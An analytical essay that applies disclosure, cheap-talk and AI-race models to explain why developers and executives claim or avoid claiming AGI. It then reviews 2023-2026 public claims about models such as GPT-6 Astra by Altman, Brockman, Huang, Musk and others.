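In Verrecchia's model, disclosure has a fixed cost, perhaps because someone has to verify the information or because competitors and regulators will use it. Suppose proof costs every developer 0.1. A developer at 0.2 is left with 0.1 if it proves its capability. It also gets 0.1 if it stays silent, because outsiders value a silent developer at the average of everyone from 0 to 0.2. Developers below 0.2 therefore stay silent, and those above it disclose.

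Dye's explanation is that a firm may be silent because it has nothing to disclose, but cannot prove that this is the reason. Suppose half of all developers have never run the tests that would reveal their capability. Investors can't distinguish them from developers that ran the tests and withheld results they disliked. Investors therefore value a silent developer at about 0.41, and every developer whose tests put it below that figure stays silent.

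AI developers can make this excuse more plausibly than most firms. Finding out whether a model meets the Charter's definition would take tests across hundreds of occupations, and a developer can honestly say it hasn't run them. It might even choose not to run them, although Dye treats ignorance as bad luck rather than a choice.

In both models, only weak developers have a reason to stay silent. In Verrecchia's, this is because the cost of disclosure is the same for everyone, so the strongest developer gains the most from paying it. But the main costs of proving AGI would probably fall only on the strongest developers, since governments have little reason to burden a company that proves its model is mediocre. Bertomeu and colleagues also doubt that a firm's cost of disclosure is unrelated to the information it holds.

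### An illustration in which the strongest stay silent

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the mechanism. A developer's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and investors pay the developer its expected capability. Proving a capability below 0.8 is free, but proving 0.8 or more costs 0.6 because it brings new legal duties, security requirements and government attention.

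A developer with capability 1 nets only 0.4 by proving it, and a developer with capability 0.8 nets 0.2. If investors pay a price *a* above 0.4 for a silent developer, everyone above 0.8 stays silent. Developers below 0.8 prove their capability if it is higher than *a*, so the silent group consists of those from 0 to *a* and from 0.8 to 1.

The price has to equal the average capability of that group. The group's size is *a* + 0.2. Its total capability is *a*²/2 for the lower part plus 0.18 for the upper part (0.2 of all developers, with an average of 0.9). This gives

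*a* = (*a*²/2 + 0.18) / (*a* + 0.2),

which simplifies to *a*² + 0.4*a* − 0.36 = 0. The positive solution is about 0.43. That is more than 0.4, so the strongest do prefer silence, as assumed.

About 63% of developers stay silent in this outcome, and nearly a third of the silent ones are the strongest in the field. The strong silent developers are worth 0.9 on average and the weak ones 0.22, but investors can't tell them apart, so they pay 0.43 for either. The weak developers benefit because the presence of strong ones raises the price investors pay for any silent company. The strong ones get less than half their worth, but would get even less if they proved what they were worth.

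The same numbers also allow everyone to disclose. If investors value silent developers at zero, a developer at 0.8 nets 0.2 by disclosing and nothing by staying silent, so it discloses. So does every other developer with anything to show. Bertomeu and colleagues prove that full disclosure remains possible whenever no firm's cost exceeds its value, which corrects the common claim that disclosure costs imply withholding. They argue, however, that the outcome with the most silence is more plausible. Developers could tell investors how to interpret their silence, and the explanation would be credible because exactly the developers who benefit from it would offer it. The 0.43 outcome meets that criterion, but this is a theoretical prediction of what markets would settle on, not an observation of what they do.

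The result also depends on the size of the cost. If proving 0.8 or more cost 0.5, a developer at 1 would net 0.5 and disclose. The average of the silent group would then fall, the next strongest developer would disclose, and eventually everyone would. This happens when the cost is below about 0.57. A government that adds to the duties on very capable systems could therefore lose sight of the developers it most wants to watch, even if each new duty is sensible by itself.

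Some evidence suggests that disclosure costs vary between firms and that outsiders can't see them. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to a sample of companies' earnings forecasts and found a substantial amount of bad news in them, which the older models would rule out. But earnings forecasts are very different from AGI announcements, because a company issues them repeatedly and everyone can compare them with the accounts within months.

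### Publishing the results and avoiding the label

In the model so far, a developer must either prove its exact capability or say nothing. Suppose it can also prove, for free, that its capability is at least 0.79, and the new burdens start only when it proves at least 0.8. Every developer with a capability from 0.79 to 1 will then prove only that it is at least 0.79. Their average capability is 0.895, so investors pay 0.895. A developer at 1 gets 0.895 this way, compared with 0.43 for silence and 0.4 for full proof.

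Grossman's buyers would take "at least 0.79" to mean exactly 0.79, because a better seller would have said more. They would be wrong here, since saying more costs 0.6. But the strongest developers would still do far better by getting a price of 0.79 than by staying silent. Silence then no longer protects weak developers, because no strong developer stays silent.

In practice, a strong developer would publish its model's results in mathematics, programming and professional exams, and decline to say whether they add up to AGI. Investors and regulators can both infer that they do, because about 95% of the developers that stop at 0.79 are really above 0.8. The tactic therefore fails if a regulator is allowed to act on its best estimate, and works only if the burdens depend on formal proof or on the developer's own label.

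Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that each remaining fact is no better than the worst of those reported. A developer with 50 test results and room for eight in its announcement would choose the top eight. Readers who took those eight as typical would overrate the model, but careful readers would not.

### Announcing without proof

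A developer can also claim to have AGI without proving it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed such statements in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the founding paper on cheap talk, meaning messages that take no money or effort to send and that nobody can check. In their model, a speaker who knows a number between 0 and 1 sends a message to a listener, who then chooses an action. In the standard example, the listener wants the action to match the number, while the speaker wants it somewhat higher.

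How much the speaker can convey depends on how far its interests diverge from the listener's. If the speaker wants the action to be 0.1 higher than the listener does, it can credibly say only whether the number is below or above 0.3. If the gap is 0.25 or more, it can convey nothing, because it would exaggerate if it expected to be believed.

A developer trying to raise money wants investors to think it has AGI, whether or not it does. A rational investor should therefore learn nothing from the bare statement "we have AGI". Developers still have reasons to make the statement, because they lose little by making it and some listeners will not discount it as much as they should. Even an investor who doesn't believe it may buy shares, expecting other people to believe it.

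A company can claim AGI with little risk of being proved wrong because the term has no agreed definition. Grossman contrasts a diamond seller who states a stone's weight with a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." Anyone with a scale can check the seller's statement, but the doctor's is hard to verify because nobody knows exactly what "best" means. If Halden says its model prepares tax returns with fewer errors than 90% of accountants, someone can test the claim and embarrass the company if it's false. But if Halden says it has AGI, it can answer almost any failure by pointing to a definition under which that failure doesn't count.

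People sometimes leave a term undefined on purpose. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reviews the reasons economists give for gaps in contracts. A court may be unable to verify the facts, or the parties may plan to renegotiate or expect someone better informed to settle the matter later. A party may also avoid a subject because raising it would reveal what the party knows. If Halden pressed a business partner for a precise definition of AGI, the partner might reasonably wonder how close Halden thought AGI was.

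### What makes a false claim expensive

Grossman considered a seller who will never meet the buyer again, because such a seller has the strongest reason to mislead. But AI developers return to the same investors and customers every year. Suppose a false announcement brings Halden $2 billion now but would cost it $10 billion in later business if people learned it was false. The announcement is profitable on average if the chance of exposure is below 20%. A vague claim can still damage Halden's reputation, but it is less likely to be exposed because few failures would clearly refute it.

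Statements to investors can lead to lawsuits, so a company's lawyers have reason to prefer "we believe we are approaching AGI" to "our system is AGI". The threat of a lawsuit may make claims vaguer without making them more honest.

Rivals have the expertise and the motive to dispute an announcement, but that motive makes them less reliable critics, because they would gain from denying the claim whether or not it was true. A rival may also hesitate to set a high standard for AGI if it hopes to announce its own next year. A rebuttal is most informative when it names a specific task the system fails, so that others can try it.

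Grossman offers another remedy for qualities that nobody can verify. A buyer can't inspect how well a car was built but can see whether it breaks down, so the manufacturer can guarantee it against breakdowns. In his model, buyers conclude that a seller offering less than a full guarantee is hiding something. A developer that claimed AGI could agree to do a customer's accounts for a year and pay for every error. This would be far more convincing than the claim alone, but it would cover only the work in the contract. Grossman also assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the quality of the product, whereas an AI system's errors also depend on what the customer asks it to do and the records it works with.

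### Knowledge in a race

Investors lose money if they overestimate a developer, so they have reason to discount vague claims. A rival developer or a hostile government may lose more by underestimating a developer than by overestimating it. The same claim can therefore fail to convince investors and still frighten a competitor into moving faster.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1 a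 team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

They compared three situations. With two teams, the formulas for safety (up to a limit of 1) are fairly simple:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, both teams choose μ/2*e*.
- If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *x*/(1 + *e*). Weak teams take more risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise.
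- If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead. It can afford caution only if the other team is far behind.

These formulas give the following chances of disaster for two sets of values.

| What the two teams know | μ = 2, *e* = 1 | μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, and Armstrong and colleagues find that it is never more dangerous than the alternatives. Open knowledge, which lets teams know about each other, is more dangerous than private knowledge in the left-hand column but safer in the right-hand one, where enmity is lower and cutting corners makes more difference to who wins.

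Suppose Halden has a capability of 1.5 in the left-hand case. If each team knows only its own capability, Halden chooses a safety level of 0.75. If both capabilities become public and the rival is at 0.2, Halden can choose full safety and still win. If the rival is at 1.4, Halden chooses only 0.1. Halden would therefore gain from openness when far ahead and lose badly from it when the race is close, but it couldn't tell which applied without knowing its rival's capability.

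In this model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed that assumption in a model where two states compete for a powerful and dangerous military technology. A lead improves a state's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee a win, and its effect grows with a quantity they call decisiveness, *m*. A lead of 0.1 in net performance gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 99% when it is 50.

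They found that open knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, above an *m* of about 6 for the values they plotted. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot and cutting corners gains little, so the reduced competition outweighs the added corner-cutting. Knowing nothing was again at least as safe as private knowledge.

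Decisiveness may rise as a technology gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments understood much better what a bomb required, and secrecy and spending both increased. If AI follows this pattern, news of a developer's progress would do less harm in the early years than shortly before AGI.

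Neither model includes developers that lie or choose what to reveal. In both, the race ends when somebody wins, so an announcement of finished AGI would come too late to affect it. The results apply more directly to claims of being close to AGI, or to a first AGI that rivals could still overtake.

### Missiles, satellites and hidden bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He wanted the United States to see itself as hopelessly behind and make concessions. The US Air Force already believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the Americans built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and discovered the Soviets had four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

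Khrushchev's claim was cheap talk, and it had the drawback of a real lead without the benefit. The Americans responded by trying to catch up, so he got no concessions. A developer that bluffs about AGI runs a similar risk if it has well-funded rivals.

The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 was a real demonstration. President Eisenhower treated the American satellite programme as urgent only after the launch, and the United States put up its own satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between the 1970s and 1990, and its rivals didn't start programmes in response because they didn't know how far behind they were.

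These cases show that the model's mechanisms are possible, but they don't test the model because they were chosen to fit it. South Africa's secrecy may have mattered less than the fact that few of its enemies could have built a bomb anyway. States also sometimes reveal a weapon to deter others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their hydrogen bomb tests in 1952 and 1953.

The reaction to a claim also depends on how strong and how hostile the lagging rival is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of technology races between states, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. Revealing a large lead to such a rival might do little harm.

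### When governments think AGI is a sprint away

Governments are a special audience because they can spend far more than most companies and can change the law. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) argue that government behaviour could change suddenly. As long as AGI requires theoretical breakthroughs that nobody knows how to make, more money buys little progress. Once researchers have broken the problem into parts that many teams can work on at once, a government could fund a "sprint" and finish within a few years. Levin and Maas compare the scale of such a sprint to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which each took about 0.4% of American GDP at their peak, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in 2020.

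A government that thinks a sprint to AGI is impossible has little to lose by cooperating. Once it decides a sprint would work, it has to assume that its rivals may decide the same, and it may start first in case they do. Levin and Maas think this could happen even if the government isn't certain that AGI is within reach, and even if no government wanted AGI for aggressive purposes.

The effect of an announcement depends on how close governments think AGI is. While they consider it remote, a developer's claim to be close mostly attracts investors. Once they think it is near, the same claim could bring export controls, restrictions on foreign staff or a competing state project. It could also bring government money, though a developer that wanted the money without the publicity would have reason to brief officials in private.

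Levin and Maas suggest watching what laboratories and governments do, since their decisions may reflect unpublished information. A laboratory that suddenly seeks and gets much more money has probably found something useful to spend it on. In 2020 they thought AGI was not yet a sprint away, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding. Amazon's investment in OpenAI alone has since exceeded that level. By their reasoning, this is some evidence that AGI is closer, but it is weak because investors may expect large profits from systems that fall well short of AGI.

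They also want researchers to develop shared public measures of how close AGI is. They recognise that such measures could start a race but think it worse for governments to guess in secret. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, at least for evenly matched, bitter rivals. The disagreement depends largely on whether secrecy would keep governments ignorant or leave them with exaggerated fears, as in the missile race.

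### What would count against these models

The models suggest several patterns in what developers say, and the record could contradict each of them.

1. Developers will usually claim AGI in terms that nobody can test. A developer that named its test in advance, let outsiders run it and accepted the result would be a counterexample.
2. Where the label brings heavy duties, the developers with the strongest results will publish them but avoid the word. If the leaders readily accepted both the label and the duties, the worked example would be a poor guide.
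3. A company will sound more certain about AGI when it is raising money than when it is talking to regulators or judges. Consistent statements to all of them would count against this.
4. OpenAI will use the word more freely after April 2026, when the AGI clause ended. Brockman's welcome to the "AGI era" fits, but one remark is not a trend.

Even if all four held, they could have other explanations. A company may sound more confident while raising money because it raises money after its research has gone well.

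The models also treat silence as a decision a developer makes once, but in a real company anyone who knows the secret can reveal it later. If 300 employees know about an AI model and each has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 78%. Silence might delay recognition of AGI by months, but it would be hard to maintain for many years.

People at the same developer can also have different incentives to announce. Researchers may want credit for a discovery that the company's lawyers would rather not describe, and employees who own shares may gain from an announcement that harms the company later. Outsiders may hear from whoever was least cautious and mistake that person's view for the company's strategy.

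Finally, the disclosure and cheap-talk models don't allow for sincere error. In them, the speaker either knows the truth or knows that it doesn't, and chooses its words for profit. But people who join a company to build AGI are probably more inclined than most to think they have built it, and their mistaken announcement would sound just like a bluff. The company's next actions might help to distinguish a mistake from a bluff. A company that believed it had AGI would have reason to spend heavily on guarding it, although a determined bluffer could do that for show.

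## The record of public claims that AGI is here

People at AI companies have claimed to see something like AGI since at least March 2023, when Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They tested an early version of GPT-4 on problems in subjects including mathematics, programming, medicine and law, and concluded that one could reasonably see it as an early but still incomplete AGI. Microsoft was building GPT-4 into its products and stood to gain from excitement about it, but its licence from OpenAI would not have covered a finished AGI. Describing GPT-4 as early but incomplete AGI suited both interests. The researchers may still have believed exactly what they wrote, and they may never have seen the licence.

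Musk told a court in February 2024 that GPT-4 was AGI. If the court had agreed, Microsoft would have lost the model. A year later, Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI milestones, while Microsoft could lose a great deal if OpenAI declared one. Both statements suited the interests of the men who made them, so outsiders could learn little about AI from either.

### Altman's changing use of the word

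Altman's statements are harder to match to a single interest, because he has both promised AGI and played down the term. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, according to Goldman (2025) in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. When he launched GPT-5 that August, he called it "clearly a model that is generally intelligent" but said it was not yet AGI, because it did not keep learning from what it encountered after release. The Star's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT-5 as AI race accelerates* (2025) quotes him saying that such learning "feels like it should be part of an AGI". The same week he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Sun (2025) in *OpenAI CEO Says 'AGI' Term Losing Relevance*.

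OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft that summer, but Altman's coolness about AGI doesn't support the theory that he was bargaining, because the opposite stance would have fit it equally well. Talking AGI up would have strengthened OpenAI's threat to declare it, while talking it down could have made the AGI clause look like something OpenAI could easily give up. He may also have been cool about AGI because GPT-5 was out and was not AGI.

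Later, on the Big Technology Podcast, he suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by", in the words of Windows Central's headline. On the Sources podcast he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", but also said it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that he saw no significance in declaring AGI and said people at OpenAI talked much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". Sources' *Trailer* dates the Sources episode to 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI launched its next model, GPT-6 Astra.

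Around the same time, Altman showed Astra to a group of important customers. According to an interview article by Axios (2026), he told them he expected it to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", and added, "That's a very AGI-like thing." So he used the term warmly with potential buyers and dismissively with a podcast host. This is roughly what the theory of cheap talk predicts, but the evidence is thin, because he was describing one ability to the customers rather than declaring AGI, and because potential investors also listen to podcasts.

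### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on Thursday 3 September 2026. It had trained the model on more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run so far. At a briefing for reporters that day, Brockman said that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that he thought it reasonable to call Astra the first AGI. He said people would probably look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and he thought "it might be about this model".

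Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. But he also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to NDTV, which cites The Verge. When he told a reporter that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the account quoted by Siegler. That description makes it hard to say what would count as reaching AGI. He then closed the briefing with his welcome to the "AGI era".

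Headlines made Brockman's claim sound firmer than it was. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) opens by reporting that Astra "qualifies", but the remarks it quotes are that readers should decide and that Brockman thinks "we're there". He was definite that he thought AGI had arrived, but much less definite about which model achieved it.

He had been even more tentative in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which the business newsletter Stratechery recorded before the announcement. He said the AGI era had begun "in some ways", and expected Astra, its predecessor or its successor to cross most people's threshold for AGI. He recalled that OpenAI's founders had imagined a moment that everyone would recognise, but said "it hasn't played out like that at all".

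That is close to the claim of quiet arrival, and it comes from the president of the company best placed to publicize AGI's arrival. The view is also convenient for him, because if AGI has no date of arrival, nobody can show that he got the date wrong.

Brockman did not say which definition he was using. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) attributes the definition "generally smarter than humans" to him and says it comes from OpenAI's Charter. But the phrase comes from a different OpenAI page and does not appear in his reported remarks. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by an association of AGI researchers, found no definition, test or threshold in what he said.

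The interview hints at how Brockman's standard compares with Altman's. The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously, which Altman had found missing from GPT-5. Brockman replied that it was a detail whether a system stored its memories inside the model or in a scratchpad, a file of notes it could read later. He cared whether it could learn from people and adapt to their needs. A model that keeps good notes might therefore meet Brockman's standard in 2026 and fail the one Altman described in 2025. Perhaps note-taking worked better than anyone expected, as Brockman says it did. But OpenAI has never announced that it changed its mind on this point, so someone relying on Altman's remark would not know whether it still applied.

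Brockman's main evidence was Astra's ability to operate a computer. He said it could fill out forms and work through spreadsheets "often at superhuman speed". He also cited its score on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games. OpenAI's own GDPval test, which covers economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, is closer to the Charter's definition of AGI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reported that the launch materials left it out. Tech Trenches criticized the same omission, while conceding that a high GDPval score would not have proved AGI and that the missing score does not disprove it. OpenAI may have had an ordinary reason for leaving it out, but anyone claiming AGI under the Charter would be expected to mention the one in-house test that measures paid work.

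OpenAI was more careful in its official statements than its president was. Goldstuck's sceptical column *AI is now superior to humans* reports that OpenAI's launch page calls Astra its most intelligent and aligned model but does not say that it is AGI. Business Standard also found no formal claim of AGI in the launch materials, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI's official X account listed test results without using the term.

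Earlier that week, however, OpenAI had formally classified Astra at the "critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, and had restricted the strongest of those capabilities to a small group. So OpenAI was willing to make an official statement about Astra's capabilities when it had a written threshold and a procedure to follow. It no longer had a procedure for AGI, and Brockman spoke for himself.

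Goldstuck suggested that OpenAI should have let Astra run the briefing to make the claim more convincing. Reporters change the subject and challenge answers, so the briefing would have tested Astra's judgement, and failure would have been embarrassing. It would still have covered only one job, and Goldstuck reports that, according to the launch materials, Astra "waits for your input" before consequential decisions. That precaution is sensible, but it fits poorly with the Charter's phrase "highly autonomous".

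### Jensen Huang and the chips

On Sunday 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived" on X. He congratulated OpenAI and said it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more "coming online next". He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built the campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained the model, and who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". As The Next Web points out, both men's companies had supplied infrastructure for the model.

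Both men had a financial interest in the claim. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Crusoe has been raising about $3 billion from investors. The Next Web suggests that Huang could be blunter than Brockman because he "had a market to address", while Brockman had to protect his company. Huang also risked less, because if Astra turns out to be less than AGI, customers will complain to OpenAI, and Nvidia's chips will still have worked as advertised.

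Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He also asked whether Huang had a financial reason to declare AGI. Huang plainly did, but the missing definition is the stronger objection, because it would also apply to a claim made by someone with no financial stake.

Huang had used a definition six months earlier, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman on 23 March 2026, "I think we've achieved AGI." AGI here meant an AI that could create a company worth $1 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, credits Huang with this definition, but Intelligibberish's *AI News* (2026), a small daily digest, says that Fridman proposed it. The digest adds that Huang would count an AI that built a popular app, earned a billion dollars and then shut down. In September,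 Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that nobody had yet seen an AI build such a business.

Huang's two claims are hard to reconcile. If AGI had arrived by March, it could not have arrived again with Astra in September unless he had raised the standard, and his September post does not mention a higher one. In March he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that carries out tasks for its user (TechSpot, 2026). A product's popularity shows that people find it useful or amusing, but does not show that it can run a company.

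On the day Huang posted about Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no laboratory had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He called for extreme caution and expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. His view was compatible with Huang's, since a model can be AGI and also be a reason to slow down. But Pachocki's essay was a better guide to what OpenAI thought of Astra, because he oversaw the research, while Huang's company supplied OpenAI's chips.

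### What investors made of it

If companies claim AGI to raise money, it matters whether investors respond. US markets were closed on Monday 7 September, so investors there had their first chance to react to Huang on Tuesday. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2%. Nvidia fell 2%, after slipping 0.3% following Huang's claim in March. Luria thinks the companies most dependent on OpenAI gained because Astra had put it back in the lead for the first time in about a year. If so, investors were responding to the model and not to the term "AGI".

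Share prices are a poor test of belief in AGI. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would show that belief more clearly. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about one point to real rates. If investors expected AI to raise growth from 2% a year to 10%, real rates should rise by about eight points. That could push Nvidia's shares down, because a profit of $100 ten years from now is worth about $82 today at a real rate of 2% but only $39 at 10%.

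Real rates have not behaved that way. They have risen three to four percentage points since 2021, which Halperin attributes partly to spending on data centres, but Astra's launch added little. He cites a paper by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, economists at MIT, who found that long-term US Treasury yields have fallen on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. Halperin takes this as a sign that the releases disappointed investors.

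These figures suggest that bond investors do not expect explosive economic growth soon. They do not settle whether Astra is AGI, because a system could match people at most cognitive tasks and still spread through the economy slowly. An announcement could also still help a company raise money, because a company selling shares needs to persuade only potential buyers, who are likely to be more enthusiastic about AI than the average buyer of government bonds.

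### Musk on superintelligence

By November the claims had moved on to superintelligence, usually meaning AI far beyond the best humans in most fields. On 22 November 2026 Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and that the world had entered the singularity, a hypothetical period in which AI speeds up technological change so much that humans can't predict it. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista reports that he was replying to a comment by Liv Boeree about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem. Two days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had announced that he and Claude had proved it.

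Musk did not name the superintelligent model or give evidence in his post. He has his own AI company and gains when people think the field is about to transform everything. But he was admiring a competitor's feat, so simple self-promotion explains his claim less well than it explains Huang's.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that he had just learned that superintelligence had arrived, "but we still don't have level 5 self-driving", meaning a car that needs no human driver under any conditions. He noted that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and said that robots cannot match an untrained eight-year-old. LeCun is not neutral either, since he left Meta to found a company that builds AI on different principles from today's language models.

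LeCun's examples count against any definition of AGI that includes physical skills, but not against one limited to work at a computer, such as Mollick's. Musk seems to have been thinking of mathematics, and LeCun of cars and robots, so both could be right about what the machines can do and still disagree about what "AGI" means.

### Comparing the claims with the stakes

The table lists the main claims and denials in date order. The stakes column shows what each speaker could gain or lose, which may not be why they spoke.

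| Date | Speaker and position | Definition used | Evidence offered | Stake | Formal declaration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Bubeck and colleagues: GPT-4 is an early, incomplete AGI | Broad ability across many subjects | Their own experiments | Work for Microsoft, which sold GPT-4 but would lose rights to AGI | No |
| February 2024 | Musk: GPT-4 is AGI | Reasoning better than the average human | GPT-4's test results | Was suing OpenAI and owned a rival | No, but he asked a court for one |
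| February 2025 | Nadella: self-declared AGI means nothing | 10% growth in the world economy | The absence of such growth | Microsoft would lose from a declaration | No |
| August 2025 | Altman: GPT-5 is not AGI | Must keep learning after release | GPT-5 does not | GPT-5's launch; talks with Microsoft | No |
| 23 March 2026 | Huang: AGI achieved | Can create a $1 billion company | Popularity of AI agents | Sells chips; invests in OpenAI | No |
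| 1 September 2026 | Altman: AGI "sort of" here | None; calls the term poorly defined | Many people would say so of current models | Astra's launch; a planned IPO | No |
| 3 September 2026 | Brockman: "I do think we're there" | None | Computer use; test scores | Astra's launch; a planned IPO | No |
| 6 September 2026 | Huang: AGI has arrived | None | Astra | Sells chips; invests in OpenAI | No |
| 22 November 2026 | Musk: superintelligence has arrived | None | None in the post | Owns an AI company | No |
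| 22 November 2026 | LeCun: doubts it | Implies physical skills | Self-driving cars; robots | Founded a company with a different approach | No |

No one in the table made a formal declaration. Musk came closest in 2024, when he asked a judge to make one. Of the people who said in 2026 that AGI or superintelligence had arrived, only Huang, in March, tied the claim to a definition, as the theory of cheap talk would predict. People who denied that AGI had arrived gave clearer standards, perhaps because it is easier to name something a machine cannot do than to list everything it would have to do.

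Statements that go against the speaker's interest are usually more informative, but there are few of them. ARC Prize could have gained publicity by saying that its test had detected the first AGI. Instead, it called Astra's results meaningful progress and said, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." That statement also partly served its interests, since an organisation that designs tests for progress towards AGI has more to do while AGI is still some way off. Altman likewise gave up some publicity when he volunteered at the launch of GPT-5 that it lacked something important, although he may also have been avoiding a quarrel with Microsoft.

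Some people with less to gain also think AGI is here. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* takes that position, though it complains that Huang's post "sounded more like marketing than measurement". Forrester sells research and advice to companies, so it benefits from interest in AI, but it does not depend on OpenAI or any other developer being first. It accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts, and names Marcus, who has a bet on whether AI will manage ten difficult tasks. As Roytburg describes the list, one task is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which is supposed to be within reach of a well-educated adult, although very few could do it. Critics who have bet against AGI also have a stake in how people define it, though mostly a reputational one.

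### Why Brockman's timing cannot reveal his motive

Brockman spoke 129 days after the amended Microsoft agreement ended the AGI trigger, by Tech Trenches' count, so he cannot have been trying to escape the payments. The old contract may help explain why he had not said it sooner. Under the October 2025 terms, a declaration of AGI would have lifted limits on Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology, and the two companies could have argued for months about whether "we're there" was a declaration. OpenAI therefore had good reason to discourage its president from saying it until the trigger ended in April. But Astra was not available before April either, so he may equally have stayed silent because he had no model he thought good enough.

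One of the events that would oblige Amazon to invest up to $35 billion remains secret and might be AGI. Tech Trenches quotes Brockman's reply as "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". Taken literally, that rules out an AGI trigger in the Amazon agreement as well, but he was answering questions at a product launch and was probably thinking only of Microsoft.

Critics most often cite fundraising as the motive. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, agreed with Altman that the term was marketing. But he told Information Age that it still mattered to OpenAI, which in his view has to claim AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI had raised money in March at a valuation of $852 billion and confirmed in June that it had confidentially filed for an IPO. But a company that needed investors to believe it had AGI would hardly want its chief executive to call the term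 irrelevant two days before the launch. Altman may have been reassuring sceptics while Brockman excited enthusiasts, though that explanation would fit almost anything the two men said.

Siegler, who was disappointed by the flippancy, thinks Brockman used the term for marketing and that doing so had no downside for OpenAI. The claim did bring publicity, but it would have done so even if Brockman was simply answering a reporter's question honestly, and there is some evidence that he was. Earlier in 2026, in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said that the debate over how far text models could go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI". In the Stratechery interview, he traced his interest in intelligent machines to reading Alan Turing's 1950 paper when he was first learning to program. Although both interviews were also good publicity, someone who has hoped for AGI that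 long, and has said publicly that it was coming, may well see it in the best model his company has built.

The date of Brockman's claim rules out one of these explanations but does not help to choose among the others, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before looking at the calendar, someone gave a 30% chance that he wanted to escape the payments, 30% that he wanted to raise funds, 20% that he wanted publicity, and 20% that he simply believed it. The trigger had gone by the time he made the claim, so the first chance drops to zero. The other three explanations all predict a claim at the launch of OpenAI's strongest model, when investors and reporters are paying attention and the evidence for AGI is better than ever. If they predict it equally well, their chances stay in the same proportion and rise to about 43%, 29% and 29%. Brockman could also have had more than one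 motive, believing what he said and being glad that it helped to sell Astra.

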